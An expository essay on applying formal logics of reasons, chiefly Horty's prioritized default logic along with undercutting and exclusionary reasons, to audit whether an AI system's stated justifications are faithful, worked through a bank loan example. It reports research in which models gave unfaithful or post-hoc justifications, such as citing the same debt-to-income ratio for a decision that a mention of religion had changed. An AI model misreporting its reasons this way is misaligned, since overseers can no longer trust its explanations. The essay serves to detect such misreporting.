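# Using formal logics of reasons to check the justifications AI systems give

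## What a justification claims and what it means for it to be faithful

A logic of reasons is a formal model of how considerations support a conclusion, outweigh one another and cancel one another. The fullest is the philosopher John Horty's default logic, which represents reasons with defaults, which are rules that let one draw a conclusion from a premise unless something stands in the way. A large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) can now explain why it graded an essay as it did or why it favours one treatment over another, and the explanation often reads like one a competent person would give. Logics of reasons offer a way to check such explanations, because putting an explanation into a logic turns it into definite claims about which considerations support which conclusions, and about what would follow if the facts were different.

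Whether the stated reasons support the conclusion is a separate question from whether the system acted on them. A careful reader with some knowledge of the subject can judge support from the text, but finding out what the system acted on requires examining the system.

Suppose a bank asks a language model for advice on a loan application. The model recommends approval and gives its reasons. It writes that the applicant's steady income favours approval and that missed payments outweigh the income, but that the missed payments do not count because of a fault in the bank's payment system.

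This justification (the text in which a system states its reasons for an answer) contains several kinds of claims. Some are about facts, such as that the income is steady and that the payment system failed. Others are about which facts are reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against a conclusion or an action, and how strong those reasons are. Steady income is a reason to approve, and missed payments are a stronger reason to refuse. The system failure takes away the force of the missed payments, which philosophers call undercutting, and leaves the income unopposed. The failure is not itself a reason to approve or refuse, since a software fault at the bank does not make anyone a better or worse borrower. Finally, the model presents all this as what led it to approve. If that is true, the same model should advise refusal in a case where the payments were missed but the payment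 system was working.

Such expectations can fail. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where adding one sentence about an applicant's religion changed a model's loan decision, but the model justified both decisions by citing the same debt-to-income ratio.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers studied this gap in people long before anyone studied it in machines. *Basing for the Bayesian* (Gibbs 2019) borrows a case from John Turri about two jurors in a murder trial. Both listen closely and understand the evidence, which gives them good reason to think the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit believes he is guilty because of that evidence. Miss Not isn't persuaded by it, but believes he is guilty because he looks suspicious.

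The jurors hold the same belief and have the same evidence for it. A belief has propositional justification when the person has good reason to hold it, as both jurors do. It has doxastic justification when the person also holds it on the basis of those good reasons, which Miss Not does not. The jurors differ in the basing relation, which Korcz defines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. *Basing as Conjuring* (2015) also applies the relation to intentions, preferences, choices and actions, so it covers a loan recommendation as well as a verdict.

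An operative reason is a reason on which someone actually bases a belief or a decision. Sylvan, in *Epistemic Reasons II*, takes the term from T. M. Scanlon and points out that an operative reason need not be a good one, and that not every cause of a belief is an operative reason. A man who expects to meet an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie has an operative reason, but a poor one. If a brain lesion gives a woman groundless beliefs, the lesion explains why she has them, but it is not her reason for them.

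The difference matters in practice because operative reasons carry over to the next case. Miss Not reached the right verdict on this defendant, but she may well convict an innocent man with a shifty face, however closely she follows the evidence. A bank that relies on a model's advice over thousands of applications is like a court that must seat the same juror again and again.

### What basing consists in

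Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason operative. This matters here because each way of testing an AI system assumes one of their answers, usually implicitly.

On causal accounts, a belief rests on a reason when the reason causes or sustains the belief in an appropriate way, but "appropriate" is hard to define. In Alvin Plantinga's standard counterexample, which Korcz recounts, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not part of his reason for believing that his leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Tests of language models face a similar problem. Suppose a tester deletes the sentence about the payment fault and the advice changes to refusal. Perhaps the fault had cancelled the missed payments as a reason to refuse. But the deletion also made the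 application shorter, so a model that favoured longer applications would have changed its advice too.

Kevin McCain tries to rule out deviant causal chains by defining causes through interventions. Roughly, a set of reasons is the basis of a belief if each reason is a direct cause of the belief, so that intervening on the reason would change the belief, and if the reasons together would sustain the belief without its other direct causes. Seeing Sylvia is then not part of the basis, because it affects the belief about the leg only through intermediate events. The definition also excludes early premises in a long inference. If someone infers *q* from *p*, and then *t* from *q*, their belief in *t* depends on *p* but is not based on it. This exclusion is acceptable for testing AI systems, since testers observe dependence.

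Most experiments rely on the causal account. Experimenters agree that if a reason helped produce an answer, changing the reason should change the answer, but they differ over where to intervene. They may change a fact in the input (a counterfactual test), rewrite a step in the model's written reasoning, or alter its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A changed answer is better evidence than an unchanged one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach one answer by several routes at once, so that when an experimenter blocks one route, another takes over. The blocked step may therefore have helped produce the original answer even if the answer stays the same.

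Marshall Swain's counterfactual account is broader. It admits reasons that cause the belief and also reasons that would have caused it had the actual causes been absent. Swain wanted to accommodate Keith Lehrer's case of a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of a murder because of a card reading. The lawyer then works out a complicated and correct proof of innocence, but the crime is so grisly that, without the cards, emotion would stop the proof from convincing him. Lehrer held that the proof nonetheless gives the lawyer knowledge. Swain's account gives the same result, since the proof would have caused the belief if both the cards and the emotion had been absent. Joseph Tolliver objected that, on this account, a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from it would count as basing her belief about the length on her belief about the period,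 when she actually bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length.

A tester relies on something like Swain's view when she removes a suspected influence, such as the mention of religion, and asks whether the stated reasons would then have produced the same decision on their own. The ordinary counterfactual test instead checks what actually made the difference. A model can pass the tester's check the way the lawyer does, by having a good argument available while something else determines the decision. Alvin Goldman found Lehrer's verdict unconvincing, and his side is the safer one for anyone auditing a decision-maker, because the lawyer will consult the cards again with the next client.

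On doxastic accounts, a belief is based on a reason if the believer takes the reason to be a good one for the belief. Asking a model which considerations it relied on, and accepting the reply, presupposes an account of this kind. So does the related view that a person's reasons are whatever she would offer in defence of the belief if asked, which Bondy (2017) lists separately in *Epistemic basing relation*. On that view a sincere justification could hardly be unfaithful, so the view is useless for checking whether one is faithful. Korcz gives a counterexample to the doxastic account. Ezekiel belongs to a cult and believes whatever its leader tells him, including that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. That does not make his belief in God the basis for his belief that it is raining. Likewise, a bank could instruct a model to regard income as the reason for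 all its decisions, and the model might confirm this whenever anyone asked, while its advice still depended on something else.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and cogency

A language model may state its reasons before its answer, in a chain of thought, or after it. A justification written after the answer cannot have produced it, but may still correctly describe what did. A chain of thought can help produce the answer, because the model takes its own earlier words as input for later ones, but it does not necessarily do so. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that on most tasks they could predict a model's final answer from its activations before it wrote any reasoning.

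Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's answer is correct.

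Plausibility also differs from cogency, which is how strongly the stated reasons would support the conclusion if they were true. Plausibility depends on the audience, whereas cogency depends only on the reasons and the conclusion. A bad argument in fluent banking prose may convince a tired loan officer when a good one in clumsy prose does not. If the payment system never failed, the model's justification contains a falsehood, but its reasons would still support approval if they were true.

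Barez and colleagues give four conditions for faithfulness. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would make a difference. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning and not on some ulterior factor. The account must be complete, disclosing every critical cause. Finally, the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its subject, such as logic or law. They list soundness among conditions they call jointly necessary, but concede that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. They are right to concede this, and it is simpler to treat soundness as part of cogency rather than faithfulness.

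A justification can be cogent or faithful without being both. Suppose the model approves every applicant from a certain postcode, and would have approved this one even if the payment system had worked perfectly. Its justification is as cogent as before but entirely unfaithful. Now suppose instead that the fault lasted one afternoon, the missed payments stretch over two years, and the model, given both facts, writes that the fault cancels all of them. If the fault really did lead it to disregard the whole record, the justification is faithful but weak. Miss Not could likewise give a cogent but unfaithful justification by reciting the evidence, or a faithful but weak one by admitting that she did not like the man's face.

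A justification can also accurately report a system's reason even when that reason rests on a false belief about the world. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies the basing relation to language models and concludes that their outputs systematically lack it. Part of the evidence is that a model tuning computer programs often chose changes that worked for reasons other than those it gave. In one case, it recommended a change to reduce delays in fetching data from memory, and the program ran faster, but not because those delays had shrunk. This shows that the model was mistaken about the program, but not that it misreported its own reason, since an agent can act on a false belief and succeed by luck.

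Researchers measure faithfulness through proxies because no one can observe a model's decision process directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more exact definitions, based on two quantities for each consideration in a question. The causal effect is how far the probabilities of the model's answers shift, on average, when someone changes only that consideration. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations imply that the consideration mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the considerations in the question, so a model scores well if its explanations tend to cite considerations more often the more they affect its answers.

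This definition leaves out part of what the loan justification claims. Suppose that in one model the fault cancels the missed payments, while another model counts any mention of a fault in the applicant's favour. Both respond to the fault and both cite it, so they could get the same score even if both write that the fault cancels the missed payments, which is true only of the first. Barez and colleagues also require a faithful explanation to describe correctly how the important factors relate to one another. Testing this requires an exact statement of the relations, which a logic of reasons can supply.

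### Whether language models have reasons at all

Some philosophers and computer scientists would object that a model has no reasons, and so no operative reasons for its justifications to report. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that a language model maps input to output by learned probabilities and then draws its words at random from the resulting distribution. On Keshet's account, those words are about loans or payments only because people read them that way, much as a thermometer's "22°C" is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet reaches the same conclusion about models that write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate solutions, because they still select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and never recognise a reason as a reason.

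Keshet's argument concerns moral responsibility, and most of it is compatible with testing whether justifications are faithful. Such a test requires only that a system's answers depend stably on considerations. An engineer can find out whether a thermometer responds to the air or to sunlight on its casing without any view on whether it understands temperature. Keshet accepts that treating a system as if it had beliefs can help predict what it does, but he denies that this makes the beliefs meaningful for the system. Chacón Sartori similarly uses words such as "grounded" for measurable properties of outputs, without implying anything about inner experience. Matton and colleagues' definition requires only inputs and samples of a model's answers. It can handle randomness in those answers because it compares their probabilities rather than single replies.

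The reply does concede that stable dependence falls short of basing as philosophers understand it. Sylvan adapts an example from Paul Boghossian about a pessimist who, whenever he thinks that some food is good, then thinks that so much food is bad. The first thought regularly causes the second, but he does not believe the second *for the reason that* the first is true. Sylvan proposes that a person must also treat considerations of that kind as reasons for conclusions of that kind. This does not require the concept of a reason, just as a cat can treat a mouse as prey without having the concept of prey. It is an open question whether a language model can meet even this weaker condition. A bank can leave that question open, provided that it tests the dependence over many applications and wordings, so that it does not mistake an accidental effect of phrasing for the influence of a missed payment.

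Keshet's objection still applies when a model's decisions don't depend on the stated reasons in a consistent way. He describes a model that produces the claim that one ought to keep promises in one context and a justification for breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. If a model's treatment of missed payments varied like that between applications, and nothing in the files explained the difference, no justification it produced could be faithful, because there would be no consistent way of deciding to describe.

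## How default logic turns reasons into conclusions

A consistent way of deciding on loans has to cover applications in which some facts favour approval and others favour refusal. Ordinary deductive logic handles these badly because it is monotonic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, if a set of premises entails a conclusion, adding more premises never removes that conclusion. Suppose a bank adopts the strict rule that a steady income implies approval. Nothing the bank later learns about an applicant with a steady income can then remove the approval. If the bank adds the strict rule that missed payments imply refusal, an applicant with a steady income and missed payments must be both approved and refused, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement.

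The bank could write the exceptions into its rule, so that a steady income implies approval unless there are missed payments, a recent bankruptcy, a forged payslip and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same approach for scientific laws. The list would be unwieldy, and it would omit exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. The bank would also have to rule out every exception on the list before approving anyone.

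In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) argue that it isn't enough to say, as many philosophers would, that reasons have something like weight and that one should go with the heavier side. Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch and, on the way, see your friend Max drowning in a canal. You need to weigh the promise against the rescue only if you can't do both. Whether you can may depend on what transport is available, and if the evidence about that conflicts, you have to weigh it first. A logic of reasons has to specify how the result of one such step is used in the next.

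### Defaults and priorities

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published the first default logic in 1980. His rules have the form *A* : *C* / *B*, which means that if you accept *A*, and *C* is consistent with everything you accept, you may conclude *B*. Reiter called *C* the "justification" of the rule, but it is only a condition to check for consistency, unlike the justifications that AI systems write. In the most common rules, called normal defaults, *C* and *B* are the same. For example, the bank could have a normal default that if the income is steady, and approving the loan is consistent with everything else the bank accepts, it may conclude that the loan should be approved.

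"Everything else you accept" includes the conclusions you draw from other defaults, so the definition seems to require knowing the result in advance. Reiter's solution is to guess a set of beliefs *E* and then check it. To do this, you start again from the facts, add whatever follows deductively, and apply each default whose premise you have reached and whose conclusion *E* does not contradict. If this produces exactly *E*, then *E* is an extension, a set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner could settle on.

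For an applicant with a steady income and missed payments, Reiter's method gives one extension with approval and another with refusal, because nothing in it makes either default count for more. Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, builds a theory of reasons from normal defaults, and in his system they can have priorities. His default theories have three parts:

- *W*, a set of facts;
- *D*, a set of defaults, each written *X* → *Y*, with premise *X* and conclusion *Y*;
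- an ordering <, where δ < δ′ means that default δ′ has priority over default δ.

In the slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty lists several grounds for ranking one default above another. One default may be more specific than another, as "penguins don't fly" is more specific than "birds fly". It may come from a more reliable source or a higher authority, or the reasoner may have worked out the priority for herself. The ordering need not rank every pair. Andersen and Rendsvig report in *Believing in Default Rules* that Horty holds some defaults to be incommensurable and others to be equally strong.

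### Computing the result

A scenario is any subset *S* of the defaults in *D*, and represents the defaults that a reasoner has chosen to rely on. Most scenarios are poor choices. To find the good ones, Horty defines four properties that a default can have relative to a scenario. In the version that Andersen and Rendsvig take from his 2012 book, they are as follows:

- A default is *triggered* in *S* if *W* and the conclusions of the defaults in *S* together entail its premise.
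- It is *conflicted* in *S* if *W* and the conclusions of the defaults in *S* together entail the negation of its conclusion.
- It is *defeated* in *S* if some default with priority over it is triggered in *S*, and the conclusion of that stronger default, together with *W*, entails the negation of its own conclusion.
- It is *binding* in *S* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

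A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. The condition about conflict keeps a reasoner from accepting contradictory conclusions, even when neither of two opposed defaults has priority. The condition about defeat keeps a weaker default from blocking a stronger one just because the reasoner adopted the weaker one first.

Horty uses these definitions to define a reason as the premise of a triggered default. If the default is also binding, it provides a good reason. A steady income is therefore a reason for approval only when the reasoner has a default leading from steady income to approval, and the facts or the reasoner's other conclusions establish that the income is steady.

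Now take the loan justification without the payment fault. The facts *W* are that the income is steady and that the applicant missed payments. The defaults are

- δ₁: steady income → approve
- δ₂: missed payments → do not approve

with δ₁ < δ₂. Two defaults give four scenarios.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defaults | δ₁, δ₂ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ | no |
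| δ₁ only | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |
| δ₂ only | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | yes |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |

Both defaults are triggered in every row because the facts alone establish their premises. δ₁ is also defeated in every row, because δ₂ is always triggered, has priority over δ₁ and has the opposite conclusion. A reasoner who relies on no defaults overlooks δ₂, which is binding. One who relies only on δ₁ relies on a defeated default. One who relies on both reaches contradictory conclusions. These entail everything, including the negation of each default's conclusion, so neither default is binding. Only the scenario containing δ₂ alone contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it.

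A stable scenario can still rest on circular reasoning. Suppose a justification contains two claims, that the applicant is reliable because her credit is good and that her credit is good because she is reliable, and no fact supports either. If a reasoner relies on both defaults, the conclusion of each triggers the other. Horty therefore also requires that the reasoner be able to build the scenario up from the facts. The reasoner starts with no defaults and, at each step, collects those that the previous step triggers and that are neither conflicted nor defeated in the scenario being tested. The scenario is *proper* if this process arrives at exactly that scenario. In the loan example, the first step collects δ₂ and later steps add nothing, so the scenario is proper. The circular scenario is not proper, because the process never collects either default.

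The extension is everything that follows from the facts and the conclusions of the proper scenario. Here it includes "do not approve", so the application is refused. If the applicant had missed no payments, only δ₁ would be triggered and the application would be approved. Learning of the missed payments therefore removes a conclusion, which adding a premise can never do in deductive logic.

A theory with *n* defaults has 2ⁿ scenarios, so checking them all takes longer as the theory grows. In the worst case, deciding whether a Reiter theory has an extension with a given conclusion is, as far as anyone knows, harder than any problem in NP. But a justification with a dozen defaults has only 4,096 scenarios, which a computer can check almost instantly.

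### What happens to the reasons that lose

δ₁ undergoes rebutting defeat, which means it loses to a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion. The definitions above can't yet express undercutting, the kind of defeat the payment fault causes in the full example. A rebutted reason still counts in favour of its conclusion. Your promise to Emma is still a reason to have lunch while you are pulling Max out of the canal, and the applicant's income is still a reason for approval, because δ₁ remains triggered in the proper scenario.

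Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, summarises the thesis slightly differently, saying that reasons are the premises of *used* defaults. On that reading, the income would not be a reason once the bank had refused the loan. Defining reasons as the premises of triggered defaults is better for checking justifications, because "the income favours approval but the missed payments outweigh it" and "the income is irrelevant" are different claims about how a model decides, even though both can accompany a refusal.

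A stronger reason can itself be defeated. Suppose the applicant also has a wealthy guarantor, and a default from having a guarantor to approval has priority over δ₂. The result is now approval. But δ₁ is still defeated under the definition above, because the missed payments are still a triggered and stronger reason against approval. A justification that attributed the approval to both the guarantor and the income would therefore be wrong to include the income.

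Horty's book later revises the definition, and Andersen and Rendsvig print the revised version. Roughly, stronger defaults defeat a weaker one only if the reasoner could adopt them consistently without giving up any default that they do not outrank. Adopting δ₂ would mean giving up the guarantor default, which δ₂ does not outrank. The missed payments therefore no longer defeat the income, and both the income and the guarantor are good reasons for approval. This seems better, since a loan officer who has set the missed payments aside has no other reason to ignore the income. Neither definition gives the income and the guarantor extra strength for being two reasons rather than one, which is the problem of accrual.

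### Theories with several answers

In the loan example, the priority determines the conclusion. The standard example without a priority is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. One default leads from being a Quaker to being a pacifist, and another leads from being a Republican to not being a pacifist. If a reasoner adopts either default, the other is conflicted. Each default on its own therefore forms a proper scenario, and the theory has one extension in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he isn't.

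A bold reasoner (logicians also say "credulous" or "brave") gives some standing to every claim that appears in at least one extension. Horty calls it crazy to believe all these claims, since that would mean believing both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he isn't. The bold reasoner can more sensibly treat each claim as believable, or choose one extension and accept its claims. A cautious (or "skeptical") reasoner accepts only claims that appear in every extension, and so draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. For questions about what to do, the bold approach can yield two obligations that no one can fulfil together. Thomason finds that Horty convincingly shows that arguments against the possibility of such moral conflicts fail, which leaves both approaches open.

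Many written justifications have the structure of a Nixon diamond. Suppose a model writes that a loan applicant has a steady income but has missed payments, and that the bank should therefore refuse the loan. The justification doesn't include a reason to give the missed payments more weight. Unless the analyst adds a priority, the stated reasons permit approval just as well as refusal, so they don't support presenting refusal as settled. The model may have relied on a priority that it left out, in which case it should also recommend refusing other applicants with the same mixture of facts. Or it may have chosen arbitrarily, in which case it may recommend approving the next such applicant.

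Cautious reasoning has its own difficulty when every extension contains the same conclusion for different reasons. Horty imagines a man who wants to buy a yacht and would have to put down a large deposit, which he will lose unless he can pay the balance later. His elderly parents have half a million dollars each. His brother says that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the buyer. His sister says that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the buyer. The siblings are equally reliable but contradict each other, so there are two extensions, and the buyer inherits half a million dollars in both.

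Logicians call this a floating conclusion, and the conventional view is that a cautious reasoner should accept it. Horty doubts that it justifies paying the deposit, because each sibling's report is evidence that the other is mistaken, and both may be mistaken. He also describes Henry Prakken's example, in which the floating conclusion seems acceptable. A man was born in Holland and has a Norwegian name, so he is either Dutch or Norwegian, and either way he probably likes ice skating. Horty leaves open how to distinguish the two kinds of case. For someone checking a justification, the practical course is to report a floating conclusion separately, since every extension contains the conclusion but no single line of reasoning supports it in all of them.

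### Theories with no answer

Some theories have no proper scenario. Suppose a bank approves applications by default, but approving this one would take the branch over its lending limit, and that is a stronger reason not to approve it. In symbols, the defaults are ⊤ → *A* and *A* → ¬*A*, where ⊤ is always true and the second default has priority. If the reasoner relies on neither default, the default for approval is binding, so she should have adopted it. If she adopts only that one, it triggers the stronger default against approval, which defeats it. She can't rely only on the default against approval, because nothing would trigger it, or on both, because their conclusions contradict each other.

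The priority causes the problem. A theory made up entirely of normal defaults always has at least one Reiter extension, and without priorities Horty's extensions are exactly Reiter's. When there are finitely many defaults, adding priorities can remove extensions but not create new ones, and in the branch example it removes the only one.

One such loop can also block unrelated conclusions. In an example from *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives* (Hansen 2007), your doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends ask you to go out without one, and your aunt would like a letter, listed from highest to lowest priority. The doctor's order and the friends' request form a loop, so there is no proper scenario, and nothing follows about the letter either.

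Horty mentions three ways to respond when a theory has no extensions. One could forbid defaults that form vicious cycles, generalise the definition of a proper scenario with tools from the theory of truth, or accept the problem, which he considers harmless for a cautious reasoner. A program still needs a special rule for such theories. Every statement is trivially in all of a theory's extensions if it has none, so a program that applied the cautious definition literally would endorse both approval and refusal.

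A model can repair a justification whose theory has two proper scenarios by stating a priority. Having no proper scenario is a worse problem, because the stated reasons then cannot support any answer until the model withdraws or qualifies one of them. In the branch example, the model might say that the default for approval applies only to loans within the limit.

Andersen and Rendsvig propose a different logic in which extensions always exist, though the conclusions are not always sensible. The logic ranks whole sets of defaults and selects the highest-ranking consistent sets. In the branch example, for instance, their definitions give approval because the default against it is never triggered on its own.

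Their logic can also reason by cases. Suppose an applicant is either a nurse or a teacher, the bank doesn't know which, and being either is by default a reason for approval. Approval is the obvious conclusion, but Horty's logic doesn't reach it, because the facts establish neither premise and so trigger neither default. Andersen and Rendsvig's logic gives approval because it lets untriggered defaults affect beliefs. They accept the drawback that someone who holds the default that struck matches light will also believe, before learning anything about damp matches, that a damp match would light if struck. An analyst using Horty's logic can handle the nurse-or-teacher case by adding a default with the premise "nurse or teacher", but if she doesn't notice that she needs it, she will mark a good argument as bad.

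### When one reason leads to another

Priorities become harder to interpret when the conclusion of one default is the premise of another. The best-known example is the order puzzle, as told in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017). A captain orders Corporal O'Reilly to turn the heat on in winter. A major orders him to keep the window shut in winter. A colonel orders him to open the window whenever the heat is on. It is winter, and the colonel outranks the major, who outranks the captain.

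Liao and colleagues compare three procedures, and each gives O'Reilly different instructions.

*Greedy* repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order that is applicable and consistent with the orders already applied. At the start the heat is off, so the colonel's order doesn't apply. O'Reilly follows the major's order and shuts the window, then follows the captain's and turns on the heat. The colonel's order now applies, but it is inconsistent with the orders O'Reilly has already followed.

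*Reduction* starts with a candidate outcome, treats every order that would apply in that outcome as unconditional, and checks whether Greedy then produces the same outcome. The candidate "heat on, window open" passes because the colonel's order is now unconditional and overrides the major's.

*Optimization* takes the orders from highest rank to lowest and keeps each one that O'Reilly can obey together with those already kept. A conditional order counts as obeyed if its condition is false. It keeps the colonel's and the major's orders, since he can obey both by leaving the heat off, and drops the captain's. So he must keep the window shut and has no obligation to turn on the heat.

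Horty's definitions give the same result as Reduction here. Once the captain's order has led to the heat being on, the colonel's order is triggered and defeats the major's, even though only a captain's order triggered it. Liao and colleagues describe this as judging a chain by its last link rather than by its weakest, as in Greedy.

Hansen gives a version of the puzzle in which judging by the last link looks wrong. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink. Your best friend wants you to drive if you go to the party, and an acquaintance wants you to have a drink there. Your mother matters most to you and the acquaintance least. Hansen thinks it is clear that if you go to the party, you should drive and turn down the drink. Under Horty's definitions and Reduction, you should instead drink and not drive, and under Greedy you should drink and drive. Only under Optimization, which formalises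 Hansen's own proposal, should you drive without any obligation to drink.

Hansen reached that proposal after considering a series of repairs that fail. A procedure that goes down the ranks only once can skip a conditional order before anything has triggered it. If, in descending order of rank, your doctor tells you to wear a scarf when you go out, your job requires you to go out, and your friends want you not to wear a scarf, the result is that you go out without one. Going back to the top after each step, as Greedy does, solves this case. It fails when the friends' wish ranks second and it is your sister who wants you to go out, with her wish ranked last, because the procedure adopts "no scarf" before it adopts "go out".

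Reduction, which checks a guessed outcome, restores the doctor's order, so you ought to go out in a scarf. Hansen objects to this too. Before your sister spoke, you ought to have gone without a scarf, as your friends wished, and it is hard to see why her wish, the least important, should cancel a more important one. He notes that one of Horty's approaches has the same fault.

Optimization avoids the fault by letting a conditional order count against making its condition true. The colonel's and major's orders together then support leaving the heat off. The central question in the puzzle is whether that is a fair reading of the colonel's order. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this reading is possible, but leave such interpretations out of their formal system. Hansen himself warns against reading conditional orders backwards in general. For example, if you must show your driving licence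 when the police stop you, it doesn't follow that you must avoid being stopped when you have no licence.

For beliefs, reading a conditional backwards is usually more natural. In another of Hansen's examples, you remember from physics that lightning doesn't strike people in cars. The coroner says that a man was struck by lightning, and a neighbour, whom you trust least, says that the man must have been drinking and driving. The sensible conclusion is that the neighbour is wrong. Under the last-link approach, you would instead doubt the coroner because of the neighbour's guess.

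The same thing can happen in a loan justification. Suppose a model writes that a steady income suggests the applicant is creditworthy, that creditworthy applicants should get loans, and that missed payments count against approval. Suppose also that the step from income to creditworthiness is the weakest of the three defaults and the step from creditworthiness to approval is the strongest. Horty's definitions and Reduction give approval, while Greedy and Optimization give refusal. Under the first two, the weak reason based on income outweighs the missed payments because a strong general principle links it to approval, even though the missed payments would have defeated it directly.

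In the two-default version of the loan example, where neither default triggers the other, all these procedures result in refusal. An analyst can therefore apply Horty's definitions without worrying about the order puzzle as long as the justification contains no chains. If it does contain chains, she should also run the other procedures. If their results differ, she should ask the model whether the missed payments outweigh the whole argument from income to approval or only its first step.

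## Reasons that cancel other reasons and reasons that set priorities

The two-default version of the loan example ends in refusal because it leaves out the model's claim that a failure in the bank's payment system means the missed payments do not count. An analyst can't add the failure as another reason for approval, because it only stops the missed payments from being a reason for refusal.

### Rebutting and undercutting

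The philosopher John Pollock distinguished the two ways of defeating a reason. Suppose an object looks red to you, which is a reason to believe that it is red. If a reliable friend tells you that it isn't red, you have a rebutting defeater, which Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, defines as a reason for denying the conclusion. Suppose instead you learn that the object is lit by red lights, which can make things look red when they are not. The way it looks is then no longer good evidence that it is red, although you have no new reason to think it is another colour, because red objects look red in red light too. This is an undercutting defeater, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a reason for doubting that the usual relationship between premise and conclusion holds.

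After a successful rebuttal, you should believe the opposite of what you first thought. If your reason is undercut instead, your conclusion depends on your other reasons, and if you have none, you should suspend judgement. The payment fault therefore leads to approval only because the applicant also has a steady income.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, also tests undermining, which is an attack on a premise. The model's remark about the payment system could be either undermining or undercutting. If the applicant paid on time and the system failed to record it, the remark is undermining, because there were no missed payments and the analyst should delete them from the facts. If the system rejected the payments, the remark is undercutting, because the applicant did miss them, though through no fault of her own, and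 the fact stays but no longer bears on the decision. Both readings lead to approval here, but the applicant still owes the money only on the second.

A reason can also weaken another without cancelling it. In an example from Nair and Horty, Eric and Susan see an animal from a distance and disagree about whether it is a bird. Learning that Eric has poor eyesight weakens his word, perhaps enough for Susan's to outweigh it, but doesn't make it worthless. Similarly, a payment fault that accounts for two of nine missed payments weakens the reason those missed payments provide without cancelling it.

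### Exclusionary reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz found something similar in reasons for action. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school is good but expensive, and Colin worries that choosing it would undermine his support for public education. However, he has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests. Raz holds that this promise is an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind, rather than one more consideration for or against the school. He uses the idea to explain obligations, some of which he takes to be "protected reasons". Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that, for Raz, a protected reason combines an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason that shields it from competing reasons.

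Nair and Horty treat an exclusionary reason as simply an undercutting defeater for action. Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, argues that the two differ because an undercutting defeater concerns the fact that was supposed to be a reason, while an exclusionary reason concerns the kind of choice someone is making. If something rotten gets into a burger, its tastiness is undercut as a reason to eat it, because the burger is no longer tasty. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is still tasty, but she doesn't choose whether to eat meat on the basis of taste. Similarly, a court can throw out an illegally obtained confession without doubting that it is true.

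A bank can have two kinds of reason to disregard missed payments. A payment fault makes them poor evidence about the borrower. A rule against using missed payments more than six years old bars the bank from using them even though they are still good evidence. A model that follows such a rule could consistently refuse to count old missed payments in a lending decision and still use them to estimate the chance of repayment. It could not consistently base that estimate on missed payments that the fault had made meaningless.

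Raz and Adams also disagree about what exclusion does. Raz thinks it governs motivation, so excluded considerations remain reasons but people should not act on them. For example, a judge who must impose a minimum sentence may regret it when the case calls for leniency, but should not act on the reasons for leniency. Adams objects that a promise normally concerns what people do rather than their motives, and that people cannot choose which reasons move them. Adams thinks an excluded reason stops counting towards the justification of the choice in question.

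This dispute affects what an auditor has to check. On Raz's account, whether a model obeyed the six-year rule depends on its operative reasons, so an auditor can't settle the question by reading the justification. On Adams's account, the auditor can at least tell from the text whether the stated case for refusal relies on something that doesn't count. A bank will usually want to know both. The objection that nobody can choose their motives matters less for a model, because the bank can delete the old records from the application before giving it to the model.

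### Computing with exclusion

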